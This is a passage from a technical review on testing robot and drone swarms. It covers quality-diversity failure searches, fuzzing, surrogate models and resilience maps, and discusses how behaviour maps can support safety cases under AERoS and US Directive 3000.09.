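The map from MAP-Elites showed that, surprisingly, the arm sometimes failed even when the user steered almost perfectly. If one bottle stood right behind the other, the arm stopped at the front one and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to a formula in the arm's software that made it overestimate the probability that the user wanted whichever bottle was near. Removing part of the formula fixed the examples they examined, so the simulator had not caused the failures. They also reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm.

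### Finding weaknesses in a football team

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used a method they call MADRID to test TiZero, a controller for teams of agents that had learned simulated 11-a-side football over 45 days. Each outfield player chooses its own actions, as in a swarm. A scenario consists of the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players.

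A team can concede a goal from a hopeless position without making a mistake. MADRID therefore scores TiZero's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best possible controller would from the same position. Nobody knows the best controller, so Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference controllers: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots. They estimated the regret as

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

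where V(A, B) is 1 if A scores against B, −1 if B scores, and 0 if neither does within 128 time steps. If an old version of TiZero scores against the current one, and the current one fails to score against a copy of itself, the regret is 1.

The map divides the pitch into 160 zones according to the position of the ball. With a separate layer for each reference controller, it has 8,160 cells. In about 90% of the scenarios MADRID generated, a nominally weaker controller did better than TiZero. Replays showed several kinds of mistake:

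- TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside.
- It sometimes shot into its own goal.
- Its defenders failed to tackle opponents who moved slowly with the ball.
- It shot from narrow angles when a better position or a better-placed teammate was available.

Samvelyan and colleagues also tried purely random scenarios, on which average regret was slightly below zero. A third method stored the worst scenarios but generated each new one from scratch. It nearly matched MADRID at first and then fell behind, which suggests that modifying earlier failures helps find worse ones.

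Each regret estimate is an average over only four runs, so some high scores may be partly luck, as with the drone repertoires of Engebraaten and colleagues. The repeated mistakes in the replays are stronger evidence than any single score.

### Warehouse layouts

Researchers can use the same kind of search to look for surroundings in which robots work well. Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing*, searched for warehouse layouts that let up to 200 simulated robots finish as many tasks as possible. They mapped the layouts by the number of separate groups of shelves and the average length of a trip.

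A layout was valid only if robots could reach every stop, every loading point touched a shelf, and every shelf touched at least two loading points. A solver repaired invalid layouts by changing as few tiles as possible.

With one of the two path-planning programs tested, robots jammed in every run on the standard human-designed layouts in all four test warehouses. On the best layouts from the search, they never jammed in three of the warehouses. In the fourth and most crowded, they avoided jams in 30% or 80% of runs, depending on the version of the search. In the largest warehouse, the number of robots that could work without jamming rose from fewer than 150 to more than 300.

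These results exaggerate the weakness of the human designs. For three of the warehouses, Zhang and colleagues chose the number of robots by adding more until performance in the human-designed layout dropped sharply, so they were comparing layouts in overloaded warehouses. With fewer robots, the human designs did about as well.

A central program planned the robots' paths, so they were not strictly a swarm. Still, the study shows that the layout alone can determine whether the same robots with the same software jam. An engineer looking for failures could reverse the score and search for layouts where the robots jam most easily. *Arbitrarily Scalable Environment Generators via Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) describes how to extend such searches to larger sites by training small networks that can grow a layout to any size.

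### Reducing the cost of simulation

Evaluating one warehouse layout took up to ten minutes. At that rate, 10,000 evaluations in a row would take more than two months. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts the result of a simulation. The search alternates between the two:

1. It runs many rounds of quality-diversity search using only the network's predictions.
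2. It simulates a selection of the scenarios found.
3. It adds the simulated results to the final archive and retrains the network on them.

The early predictions are poor, and the search tends to pick scenarios that the network wrongly rates as extreme. Simulating these scenarios corrects the errors. The final archive contains only simulated results, so wrong predictions cannot add false entries to it. However, the search can still miss a failure if the network rates a dangerous scenario as harmless and the program never simulates it.

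Failure searches have a further difficulty, which is that every run that reaches the time limit gets the same score. Nikolaidis describes an algorithm called CMA-MAE that deals with this by combining the map of MAP-Elites with the moving cloud of CMA-ES. Each cell has a threshold t, and a new scenario with a failure score of f earns a reward of f − t. The threshold then rises toward the new score:

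t ← (1 − α)t + αf

With α = 0.5 and a threshold that starts at 0, five scenarios in a row that each score 100 in the same cell receive rewards of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. The reward for finding one kind of failure gradually shrinks, so the search moves on to other kinds.

Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, measured what the surrogate adds. They used the joystick task and a second task in which a person labels packages while a robot arm stamps them, and the arm has to avoid the package the person is about to take. For the package task, they built two maps with different dimensions. The table gives the QD-scores after 10,000 simulated scenarios.

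| Method | Joystick task | Labeling task, first map | Labeling task, second map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| CMA-MAE with a surrogate | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| Surrogate with a gradient-based search | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |

The surrogate methods were clearly best on the first two maps, but on the third they did not significantly beat plain MAP-Elites. They saved computing time only on the labeling task, where a simulation takes a couple of minutes. Joystick simulations last a few seconds, so training and running the network took more time than it saved.

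These methods would scale poorly to large swarms. The computation CMA-ES needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, so going from 30 robots to 300, each with its own starting position and heading, would multiply it by about 100. Nikolaidis reports that simplified versions need far less computation and perform nearly as well in many cases.

### Tests for drone swarms

Drone researchers more often use fuzzing, which means feeding a system many random or partly random inputs and checking for faulty reactions. As *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) explains, a fuzzer does not need an explicit specification of expected behavior.

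*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes a fuzzer that searches for false GPS signals that make drones collide. It ranks pairs of drones by influence, then adjusts the false signal step by step toward a collision. Each test simulates a mission and takes about two minutes. The number of weaknesses found leveled off after 20 tests per starting case, but the fuzzer may still have missed some. An earlier fuzzer, *RSFuzz* (2024), uses hostile drones to disrupt a swarm. Tests covered three swarm control algorithms, and experiments on real Crazyflie drones confirmed weaknesses.

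Fuzzing can reveal failures that ordinary testing misses. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports seven types of failure in the way small drones switch between flight modes. The development team had noticed only one of them in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. Four of the six failures tested in the field occurred as they had in simulation.

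Other tools vary the weather or the obstacles. *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (2023) describes a fuzzer for groups of drones that varies conditions such as wind speed to find the limits within which the drones still meet their requirements. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes a method for single drones that first tries obstacle courses in a simplified simulator, which runs about ten times faster than the full one, and then checks predicted failures in the full simulator.

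*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) comes closer to quality-diversity. The program generates random obstacle courses within set rules, and a surrogate predicts how close a drone will come to an obstacle. The program collects the courses with the smallest predicted clearances, then swaps in others to make the collection more varied, rejecting any with a predicted clearance above 1.5 m. But it keeps the tests in a single list rather than a map that divides scenarios into cells.

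Some researchers plan the tests by hand. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) tested 34 simulated drones at four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the drones lost half their messages and knew only part of the formation they had to build. Hand-planned tests are easy to interpret, but they cover only the combinations of conditions that the researchers thought to include.

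None of these drone studies used a quality-diversity map. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) applied one to single walking robots, evolving terrains that make them fail in different ways. A similar search for drone swarms seems feasible. Beyond listing failures, as a fuzzer does, a map could show how the danger changes with, for example, wind speed and the number of lost drones.

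Testers cannot fully predict how a group of robots will respond. In *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications*, Peleska, Brüning and Huang (2026) therefore have their program choose test steps while the robots are running.

### Using varied environments to build resilience

In *QED* (Quality-Environment-Diversity), Bossens and Tarapore (2020) also built a map whose dimensions describe the environment, but they used it to evolve controllers. The map has six dimensions with four possible values each, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 cells.

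| Attribute | Normal value | Values on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed of the robots | 10 cm/s | 5, 10, 15, 20 |
| Number of robots | 10 | 5, 10, 15, 20 |
| Size of the arena | 16 m² | 4, 9, 16, 25 |
| Number of obstacles | 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Range for locating other robots | 100 cm | 25, 50, 100, 200 |
| Range of the proximity sensors | 11 cm | 5.5, 11, 22, 44 |

In each round, QED mutates a stored controller, tests the mutated version in a randomly chosen environment, and stores it if it outperforms the current controller for that environment. Each test consisted of 50 simulated runs of 400 seconds, and each search tested about 2.4 million controllers.

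Bossens and Tarapore evolved controllers for aggregation, dispersion, flocking, patrolling an arena and patrolling its border. They compared QED with three versions of MAP-Elites, one using a hand-made behavior descriptor and two using generic ones. QED filled 4,094 cells on average, while the others filled between 127 and 1,091. These counts are a weak measure of variety, because QED can reach any cell by choosing the environment. When they placed all the controllers in one common behavior space, QED covered 49 cells and the others between 26 and 55.

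They then randomly assigned each of the ten robots either no fault or one of seven faults, such as a slow wheel or a misleading sensor. They tested 250 combinations of these conditions for each task. The swarm typically lost 23% to 25% of its performance when it kept the controller that had been best before the faults, compared with 8% to 12% when it used the map's best controller for the new situation. The loss was smallest with QED.

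In a border-patrol example, robots with a slow wheel circled on the spot. With the other methods, they blocked the healthy robots, but with the QED controller, the healthy robots steered around them. That controller had evolved in an environment with more and faster robots, where avoiding others was important.

QED had a smaller relative loss in nearly all comparisons, but this measure favors maps that start out worse. If one map's best controller drops from 100 to 90 and another's drops from 85 to 80, the second has the smaller relative loss but performs worse. QED won only 9 of 15 comparisons of absolute performance after the faults, and it did badly at dispersion. With every method, the swarm lost 60% to 80% of its flocking performance even after recovery. Bossens and Tarapore suggest that robots with different faults need different controllers to move together.

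They also assumed that the swarm could find the best controller in the map without spending any time searching. Running each of the 4,094 controllers once for 400 seconds would take 19 days. A real swarm would need a faster method, such as the Bayesian search that Bossens and Tarapore tested on foraging robots.

QED and a failure map may have the same dimensions, but a QED cell holds the best controller found for an environment, and different cells hold different controllers. A failure map holds the worst scenario found in each cell for a single controller. A high score in a QED cell therefore shows that some controller can cope with that environment, but not that the deployed one can.

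An engineer could test one deployed controller on QED's grid by running it in all 4,096 environments. At 50 runs each, this would take 204,800 simulations, less than 0.2% of the number used to evolve the map. A search would still help find the worst arrangement of robots and obstacles within each cell.

### Unrealistic scenarios and unavoidable failures

A search for failures exploits any gap in the rules for valid scenarios, much as a search for controllers exploits errors in a simulator. Bhatt and colleagues found failures caused by mistakes in their own code. In some, the simulated arm could not reach objects that the real arm could. These false failures were still useful because they revealed the mistakes, which the team then fixed.

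Repairs can also distort a search. In the labeling task, the repair program moved misplaced objects to the nearest edge of the workspace, so the search was not penalized for placing them outside. Bhatt and colleagues corrected this by subtracting a penalty for the repair from the failure score.

Validity rules exclude impossible scenarios but still allow many implausible ones. Nikolaidis suggests generating scenarios with a network trained on human-made examples, so that the results resemble real ones. This makes the failures more believable, but it may steer the search away from unusual conditions missing from the examples.

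Some failures are realistic but unavoidable. If obstacles seal off half of a hall, no controller can search all of it. One remedy is to leave a way through the obstacles. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* describes placing them close enough together to challenge the drone, but not so close that its planner might find no path.

Regret is a more general test, because a failure is avoidable if any reference controller succeeds in the same scenario. If none does, the failure may be unavoidable, or the reference controllers may not be good enough. For swarms, these controllers could come from a QED map. If the map's stored controller searches 90% of a hall with five robots and six obstacles, while the deployed controller searches 40%, better software could prevent much of the failure.

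Unavoidable failures still matter to an operator, who needs to know when not to send the swarm. They belong on a map of safe operating conditions even if they reveal no fault in the controller.

### Why the share of failing cells is not a failure rate

In the search of the hall, five of the nine cells contain a failure, or 56%. This does not mean that the swarm will fail in 56% of missions. The failure rate in use is

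Σ (share of missions in cell i) × (chance of failure in cell i)

The map provides neither number, because it weights all cells equally, however rarely their conditions occur, and each cell stores the worst scenario found, which may be far from typical.

The same map can correspond to very different overall failure rates. Suppose the swarm never fails in the other four cells. If 5% of missions take place under the conditions of the five failing cells and 10% of those fail, the overall failure rate is 0.5%. If the operator instead uses the swarm mainly in crowded halls, so that 80% of missions fall in the failing cells and 90% of those fail, the rate is 72%.

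The share of failing cells also depends on the range the engineer chooses for each axis. Extending the map to halls with 60% obstacles would add many failing cells without making the swarm less reliable.

The football results show how much the two figures can differ. TiZero did slightly better than the reference controllers on random scenarios, yet a weaker controller beat it in about 90% of the scenarios MADRID generated. Neither figure measures performance in a real match, because players do not start from random positions. Bhatt and colleagues similarly note that the failures they found are rare in practice, and that observing them in a study where people used the robot freely would require a very large number of participants.

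Random testing is better for estimating a failure rate, provided that the tester samples scenarios in proportion to how often they will occur in use. A quality-diversity search can then show which rare conditions deserve extra tests. For each cell, the engineer can run fresh random scenarios to estimate the chance of failure and weight the results by how often those conditions are likely to arise. The weights have to come from records or forecasts of the swarm's use.

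## Whether a map of behaviors can support a safety case

A safety case (an assurance case concerned only with safety) is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers start with one broad claim and split it into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. They write down the assumptions behind the evidence so that a reviewer can challenge any step. A map of behaviors can support some kinds of claim much better than others.

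### An example with rescue drones

Suppose a rescue service wants to search a river valley with 20 unarmed drones that all run the same fixed controller. The main claim of its safety case is that the swarm is acceptably safe for searching this valley by day in winds of up to 8 m/s. The engineers support this with four narrower claims.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The drones stay inside the valley. | No drone left it in 3,000 simulated missions. | The simulated gusts resemble real ones. |
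| No drone flies within 5 m of a person. | No drone did so in 200 flights around dummies. | The cameras detect people as reliably as dummies. |
| An operator can land every drone within 30 seconds. | The command worked in radio tests across the valley. | The drones stay close enough together to relay it. |
| The engineers know the important hazards. | They studied accident records and a map of the swarm's behaviors. | These sources did not miss a serious hazard. |

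The engineers use the map only for the last claim. Some of the mapped swarms form a long line, and the engineers see that drones at the far end could lose radio contact. They then repeat the landing test with the drones spread along the valley. Their argument would be much weaker if they used the map to support the first claim by pointing out that none of the mapped swarms left the valley.

### Claims of possibility and claims of absence

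Let u₀ be the deployed controller, O the set of conditions the swarm may encounter (such as starting positions, weather and faults) and H the set of hazardous behaviors.

- **Possibility:** some controller in U(C), under some condition in O, produces a behavior in H.
- **Absence:** u₀ produces no behavior in H under any condition in O.

One valid run is enough to show that a swarm can produce a behavior. The claim that a swarm never produces a harmful behavior covers every condition, so no number of harmless runs can prove it, though a single harmful run would refute it.

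An unfilled cell on the map is weak evidence that the swarm cannot produce that behavior. For example, the concave path appeared in a random sample of 160 controllers, but the search that found the most behaviors overall did not find it.

The two claims also concern different controllers. A hazardous entry shows what the robots can do with some controller, which may be nothing like u₀. Even if u₀ is on the map, its entry is usually based on only a few runs.

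A claim that no controller can produce a given behavior would be even more valuable, because it would hold after any change of software. Such claims have to come from physics or mathematics. Abeywickrama and colleagues, in their AERoS process for assuring emergent behavior, limit the weight and acceleration of the cloakroom robots so that no collision can exceed an acceptable force, whatever pattern the robots form. Steinberg and Solovey's aggregation theorem also covers every controller of one kind, but it rules out guaranteed success at a task rather than a danger.

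### When a map over controllers still matters

For a deployed swarm with one fixed controller, searching over scenarios is more direct than mapping behaviors over controllers, but such a map remains useful if the controller can change.

Software updates are the most common reason for a change. A map can show how close the deployed controller is to a hazardous one. If changing one wheel speed by 0.1 turns a ring into a jam, even a small update needs thorough testing. An unfinished update also creates a mixed swarm, in which some robots run the old controller and others the new one. Mattson and colleagues define the space of such swarms as every pair of controllers combined with every ratio between them. As an update spreads through 20 drones one at a time, the swarm passes through 19 mixtures, and testing each controller separately would cover none of them.

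If robots learn while they work, as in the study by Hart and colleagues, the safety case has to cover every controller the learning process can produce. AERoS doesn't cover learning by individual robots.

An attacker who can install new software is not limited to u₀ either. A map shows some of the harm an attacker could do with the hardware, but the attacker could write a more complex controller than any the search tried. The worst entry on the map is therefore only a lower bound on the possible damage.

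The last case is a repertoire of controllers that an operator can switch between. Engebraaten and colleagues propose storing one on board so that a person can direct many drones without managing each of them. Each entry then matters more, because fewer people are watching each drone. The safety case also needs evidence about the switches. With 700 stored controllers, there are 489,300 possible switches, and simulating each one 1,000 times would take about 489 million runs. Limiting the operator to 12 approved controllers would reduce the number of possible switches to 132.

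### Following the inference link by link

Suppose the real swarm can produce a certain hazard. Engineers will see it on the map only if four things go right.

1. **The descriptor registers the hazard.** The usual motion features don't record bystanders, borders, messages or weapon commands.
2. **The search reaches it.** The search has to try a controller that produces the hazard, and a few runs can miss a state that this controller enters only occasionally.
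3. **The simulator reproduces it.** Engebraaten and colleagues found that many of their earlier controller settings were too strong for real drones, which oscillated because they could not respond quickly enough. A simulator without that delay would not have shown the problem.
4. **The test conditions match those in use.** A map made with 30 robots may not apply to 300. The searches over controllers also included no opponents, whereas an enemy could jam radios, set out decoys or chase the robots into new arrangements.

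Suppose the four steps have success chances of 90%, 70%, 80% and 80%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance that the hazard appears on the map is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 40%. If the engineers initially thought there was a 20% chance that the hazard existed, a map without it should lower their estimate only to 13%. If each step had a 99% chance of success, the same result would lower it to 1%.

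The published mapping studies do not provide the figures for this calculation, which requires knowing how many of the real robots' patterns the simulator can produce. The HeRo+ study, for example, instead measured how many simulated patterns worked on real robots.

A hazard that does appear on the map is easier to evaluate, because the engineers don't need to know what the search missed. They can rerun the behavior, on real robots if this is safe, and discard the hazard if it was a simulator artifact.

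### Estimating the behaviors not yet seen

Statistics can help with one of these links, the reach of the search. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next sample will be of a new type:

P(new type) ≈ n₁/n

where n is the number of samples so far and n₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. To see why this works, imagine setting aside one of the samples at random and checking whether its type appears among the rest. It will be missing only if that type appeared exactly once, which happens with a probability of n₁/n.

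The concave path appeared once in 160 random controllers. If no other type of behavior appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next random controller will show a new type is 1/160, or about 0.6%.

This figure estimates the combined probability of all the unseen types, which could be one type or fifty very rare ones, and does not measure whether they are dangerous. It is also imprecise with so few samples. A single unseen type that occurs in 1.9% of controllers, three times the estimate, would still have a 5% chance of appearing in none of the 160 samples. The estimate also depends on how finely a person divides the behaviors into types.

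The formula assumes that the samples are independent draws from the same distribution. Evolved archives break this assumption because each new controller descends from earlier ones. If novelty search finds one rare type of behavior and produces 30 variants of it, that type has 31 examples and no longer counts toward n₁. The estimate falls, even though the variants provide no information about the types that remain unseen. The estimate can also be too high, because a search that favors unusual behaviors may collect many one-off types that random sampling would hardly ever produce.

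The formula does not work with MAP-Elites, because the finished map holds only one controller per filled cell. If each cell counts as a type, every type appears exactly once, and the formula gives a 100% chance that the next sample will be new, however long the search has run.

Engineers can avoid the problem by drawing a separate random sample and applying the formula only to that. For a deployed controller, they should sample missions instead of controllers, with each condition as common in the sample as in real use. Suppose the rescue engineers sort their 3,000 simulated missions by what the swarm did and find two types of behavior that each appear only once. The estimated probability that the next mission will show a new type of behavior is then about 0.07%, or one in 1,500. This estimate is more useful for a safety case than the map's coverage, although it still depends on the simulator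 and the descriptor.

### Using a map to find hazards

Mapping can best support a safety case during hazard identification, the stage at which engineers list what could go wrong. Mattson and colleagues found 23 behaviors in mixed swarms and judged that the interactions behind several of them would probably not have been intuitive to an engineer. They describe two others, in which some robots surround or chase the rest, as adversarial. After watching the simulation, someone planning a warehouse swarm would know to test whether a few robots could pen in the others, a hazard they might not otherwise have considered.

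An incomplete map can still help engineers identify and prevent hazards. Each hazardous entry comes with a controller and a starting position, so engineers can replay the behavior, work out its cause and write a requirement that rules it out. They can then test the same case after every update. A false alarm wastes their time but doesn't make the swarm look safer than it is.

One objection is that people may read a map as complete, whatever its makers intended. Mattson and Brown set out to find "the complete taxonomy" of a swarm's emergent behaviors. Later the same year, Mattson and colleagues reported that this kind of search, novelty search followed by clustering, misses many interesting behaviors. A reviewer who sees only the finished map might not know that. Engineers can reduce this risk by reporting the search budget, a comparison with random sampling, and the known behaviors that the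 search failed to find.

A more serious objection is that the searches look for interesting behavior rather than hazardous behavior. Mattson and Brown filter out controllers that make robots move slowly, because slow robots are unlikely to form a pattern during a simulation. In the cloakroom, however, motionless robots are a hazard, and AERoS requires every robot outside the delivery area to move at least once every 100 seconds. A search for hazards should therefore omit such filters and use descriptors based on the relevant harm, such as the smallest distance to a person.

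The number of behaviors is also a problem. Engebraaten and colleagues write that their evolved behaviors are "simply too many to manually review". Clustering leaves fewer behaviors to review, but reviewers can miss a rare hazard if the behavior chosen to represent its cluster is harmless. Sorting the entries by a measure of harm would be better, but it works only for harms that the engineers can measure.

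Finally, simulating controllers that nobody will use leaves fewer simulations for testing the one that will be used. For a swarm with fixed, well-protected software, this objection seems decisive once the design is final. It is much weaker early on, when engineers are still choosing sensors and controllers and can avoid a hazard by changing the design.

### Other ways to verify a swarm

Other methods support claims that a map cannot.

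| Method | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Map over controllers | Robots of this kind can produce a certain behavior. | It reveals little about the deployed controller. |
| Search over scenarios | The deployed controller fails under certain conditions. | It does not give a failure rate or prove that other conditions are safe. |
| Statistical testing | The deployed controller fails less often than a stated rate. | It needs many realistic runs, and new ones after each change. |
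| Formal verification | A model of the swarm obeys a rule in every case. | The model may leave out something important. |
| Runtime monitoring | The system will detect a specified hazard in time to respond. | Someone has to define the hazard and a safe response in advance. |

Statistical testing is the most direct way to estimate reliability. No drone left the valley in the 3,000 simulated missions, which supports a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.01% at the same confidence would take about 30,000 missions without a failure.

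Formal verification can cover every case, but only in a simplified model. If each of 20 robots can be in any of ten states, there are 10²⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. A macroscopic model records only how many robots are in each state, which reduces the number to about 10 million. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama et al.) describes earlier work that built such models from differential equations and checked them with PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of outcomes. It criticizes earlier approaches for not using simulation data to build the formal models. The macroscopic model also discards information, so it can show that three robots are stationary but not that they are all in front of the fire exit.

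The probabilities in such a model can also be wrong if it assumes that robots stop independently of one another. Suppose each of 20 cloakroom robots is stationary 2% of the time, independently of the others. AERoS requires fewer than 10% to be stationary, so two stationary robots are enough to break the rule, which would happen about 6% of the time. But one stuck robot can block another, so the true figure could be quite different. Modelers would see this risk in a map that contains jams.

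Runtime monitoring checks the swarm while it works. AERoS suggests a simple monitor that flags a robot whose speed has been zero for a set time. A rule about the whole swarm is harder to monitor. The cloakroom robots have data only about their neighbors, so no robot can tell what share of the swarm is stationary. The operator may also find out late, because one proposed constraint lets robots report to the operator's terminal only when they are within 5 m of it. Responding to a violation can also create a hazard, such as when 20 drones land at once on a busy road.

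### The AERoS guidance

Abeywickrama and colleagues designed AERoS because existing robot safety standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots, cover individual robots but not hazards that arise from the swarm. They adapted it from AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring systems that use machine learning. At each of the six stages of AERoS, engineers add part of the argument and its evidence to the safety case. They return to earlier stages when they find a problem.

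AERoS does not discuss behavior maps, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Stage | What the engineers do | How a map could help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describe the swarm, its surroundings and its hazards | Suggest hazards they overlooked |
| 2. Requirements | Turn the hazards into measurable limits and have an expert review them | Test whether the limits would catch harmful patterns |
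| 3. Data | Specify the test environments, the number of runs and the measurements | Show which measurements fail to separate different behaviors |
| 4. Design | Create a controller, by hand or by evolution, and test its performance | Supply candidates |
| 5. Verification | Check the controller against the requirements | Supply difficult test cases |
| 6. Deployment | Install it on real robots, record expected differences from the tests and test again | Show which patterns to watch for |

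The requirements cover normal operation, operation with faults and the worst acceptable case. For example, the robots must come within 2 m of a person fewer than 10 times in 1,000 seconds in normal operation, and fewer than 20 times with faults. The engineers trace how one robot's failure can spread through its neighbors and become a hazard for the whole swarm, although Abeywickrama and colleagues admit that the real sequence of causes can be hard to determine.

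The data stage shows why a map cannot replace ordinary tests. AERoS calls for a representative sample of conditions and for "balance", meaning that the tests should not favor one scenario without good reason. Novelty search is designed to favor unusual cases, so its results can add difficult tests to a balanced set, but engineers should not use them to calculate how often the swarm meets a requirement.

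AERoS recommends choosing a verification method to suit each requirement. The physics of a faulty wheel is complicated, so simulation or physical tests are easier than a formal model. A probabilistic formal model is more suitable for checking how long robots spend stationary. In the final tests, engineers must be able to shut down the entire swarm in an emergency.

AERoS is still a proposal with limited testing. Abeywickrama and colleagues had not yet worked through the whole process for any swarm. They tested nearly all the cloakroom requirements in a simulator, but it reproduced a laboratory only 4 m square. The intended cloakroom would serve events with 50 to 10,000 people.

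### What military rules require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, calls for realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". It does not define emergent behavior, name a method for the analysis or specify how much analysis is enough. The standard is "sufficient confidence", and the directive leaves the details to several officials. One oversees new verification methods and minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, another oversees standards for operational tests, and a third issues guidance on testing AI.

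A behavior map could plausibly form part of this analysis, but it would not satisfy the other test requirements. Weapons must work as expected against adversaries who adapt, and they must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or ask the operator. A map would need simulated opponents and a descriptor that records weapon use, time and location to be relevant to these rules.

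The directive also covers changes to a system after its initial operational tests. Testers have to use simulation and other automated tools "whenever feasible", identify any new "operating states" and test the system's behavior in each one. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A behavior descriptor would arguably fit that definition. But testers who record only the status of each robot's software could miss a swarm that switches from a ring to a tight bunch while every robot runs the same code.

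The directive generally requires three senior officials to approve weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, once before formal development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt, such as certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive does not specify whether a new review is needed when an operator selects a different controller from a stored repertoire, so a cautious developer would submit every controller in the repertoire for the original review.

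The directive exempts unarmed platforms. An unarmed swarm that explores, relays messages and locates radio emitters, like the one Engebraaten and colleagues simulated, would be exempt even if it supported an armed unit.

These rules may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum requiring the Pentagon to update the directive. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum also orders faster adoption of AI and reverses several Biden administration oversight requirements. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, raising concerns about a rapid update and asking how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up deployment or shortened testing. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for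 updating the directive's definitions without replacing them. It is unclear whether the department has since issued the new version, so the clause on emergent behavior may not remain as written in 2023.

Written rules also do not guarantee compliance. In an October report by a congressional watchdog, officials acknowledged that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

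Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 but have not yet agreed on rules for testing them.

None of these rules or mapping studies mentions an authority that has accepted a behavior map as safety evidence, though one may have done so without announcing it. DefenseScoop notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed.
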